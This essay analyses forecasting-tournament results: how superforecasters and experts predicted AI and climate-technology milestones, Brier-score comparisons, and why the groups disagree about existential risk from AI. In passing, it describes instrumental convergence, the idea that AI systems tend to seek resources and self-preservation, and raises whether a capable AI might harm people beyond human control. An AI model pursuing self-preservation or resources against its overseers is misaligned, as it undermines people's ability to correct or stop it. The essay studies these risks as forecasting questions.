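In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports on the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

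Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
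| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This helps to explain how the two groups could be equally accurate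 overall.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

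Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 on whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave about a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040.

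In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The question asks about solving a problem and not about winning the prize, which matters for the 2027 forecast. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a proof is published before it awards the money. If the AI's part in the proof counts as substantial, the Brier scores are:

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
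|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Lower quartile of experts, by 2040 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Median expert, by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Upper quartile of experts, by 2040 | 81% | 0.04 |

The event came about 14 months after the survey, so the median expert mainly misjudged how soon it would happen. One event isn't enough to show that a 10% forecast was unreasonable, since about one in ten events given that probability should happen. But the forecast fits the pattern in the XPT, where both groups gave low probabilities to rapid progress in mathematics.

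The proof doesn't fully settle the dispute between the experts who forecast below 30% and those who forecast above 81%, because their written reasons showed that some of them disagreed about what "substantially assist" meant. An expert who gave a low forecast because she read the phrase strictly was forecasting a harder achievement, but her forecast is scored as if she had read it loosely.

### Why the groups disagree

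**Selection.** About 42% of the experts in the XPT had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the XPT report that a commenter quotes under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The movement has long treated AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Another commenter suspects that the experts who stayed to the end were unusually open to unorthodox ideas and so more willing to accept arguments about extinction. LEAP's lower figures also suggest that the choice of experts matters a great deal. But selection can only explain how people with different views ended up in different groups, not why they hold those views.

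In Field's survey, 63% of experts knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

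If ignorance were the main cause, teaching people the arguments should narrow the gap. Field had participants read a short passage about AI, usually a warning about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and their views barely changed. The 2023 study is a much stronger test than a few minutes' reading, because the sceptics read the case for concern, questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind and could summarise their opponents' arguments well. After a median of 80 hours, they still put the chance of a catastrophe at about 0.1%.

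Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups started from different precedents. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants noted that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

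Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study drew different lessons from this. One argued that the concerned side has to rely on theory because it is predicting something that has never happened, so its use of long arguments doesn't necessarily reflect a general preference for them. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade skilled forecasters is a strong sign that the concerned side's argument is too weak. The second point is weaker because the researchers picked the sceptics for their scepticism. It still has some force, because the XPT's superforecasters weren't picked that way and few of them were persuaded either.

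The choice of precedent seems to best explain why the gap persists after discussion. It accounts for how people can agree about the next few years, understand each other's arguments and still make forecasts for 2100 that differ by a factor of more than 100. But the evidence comes mainly from what 22 people said about their own reasoning, and people don't always know why they believe what they do.

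### What short-run accuracy can settle

Short-run results can show who understands the pace of AI. The XPT's experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025, and its superforecasters gave it 2.3%. For a reader who initially trusts both groups equally, the result multiplies the odds in the experts' favour by 3.7 and raises trust in them from 50% to 79%. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI results would give odds of about 65 to 1. Those odds are far too high, because the same advances in language models lay behind all four results, which therefore amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

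The next large test of the two groups comes in 2030, when an XPT question resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A reader who started with equal trust in both groups should put 90% of it in the experts if he has said so, but only 52% in the superforecasters if he hasn't, because both groups expected that he wouldn't.

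Trusting someone's forecast of AI progress only partly justifies trusting their forecast of extinction. Both the sceptics and the concerned participants expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. If AI progresses faster than the sceptics expected, they should raise their estimates of extinction risk somewhat, since LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely. But faster progress can't show whether a very capable AI would want to harm people, or whether people could stop it.

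Reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the sceptics' forecast was better than the concerned group's. Suppose a reader in 2023 gave equal trust to the concerned group's 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics' 0.12%. The concerned group's forecast implies an 80% chance of avoiding one, and the sceptics' implies 99.88%. If none occurred, the reader's trust in the concerned group should fall only from 50% to 44%. The change by 2030 would be too small to notice, because both groups expected most of the danger later. A catastrophe would be decisive evidence for the concerned group's forecast, but there might be no survivors to score it.
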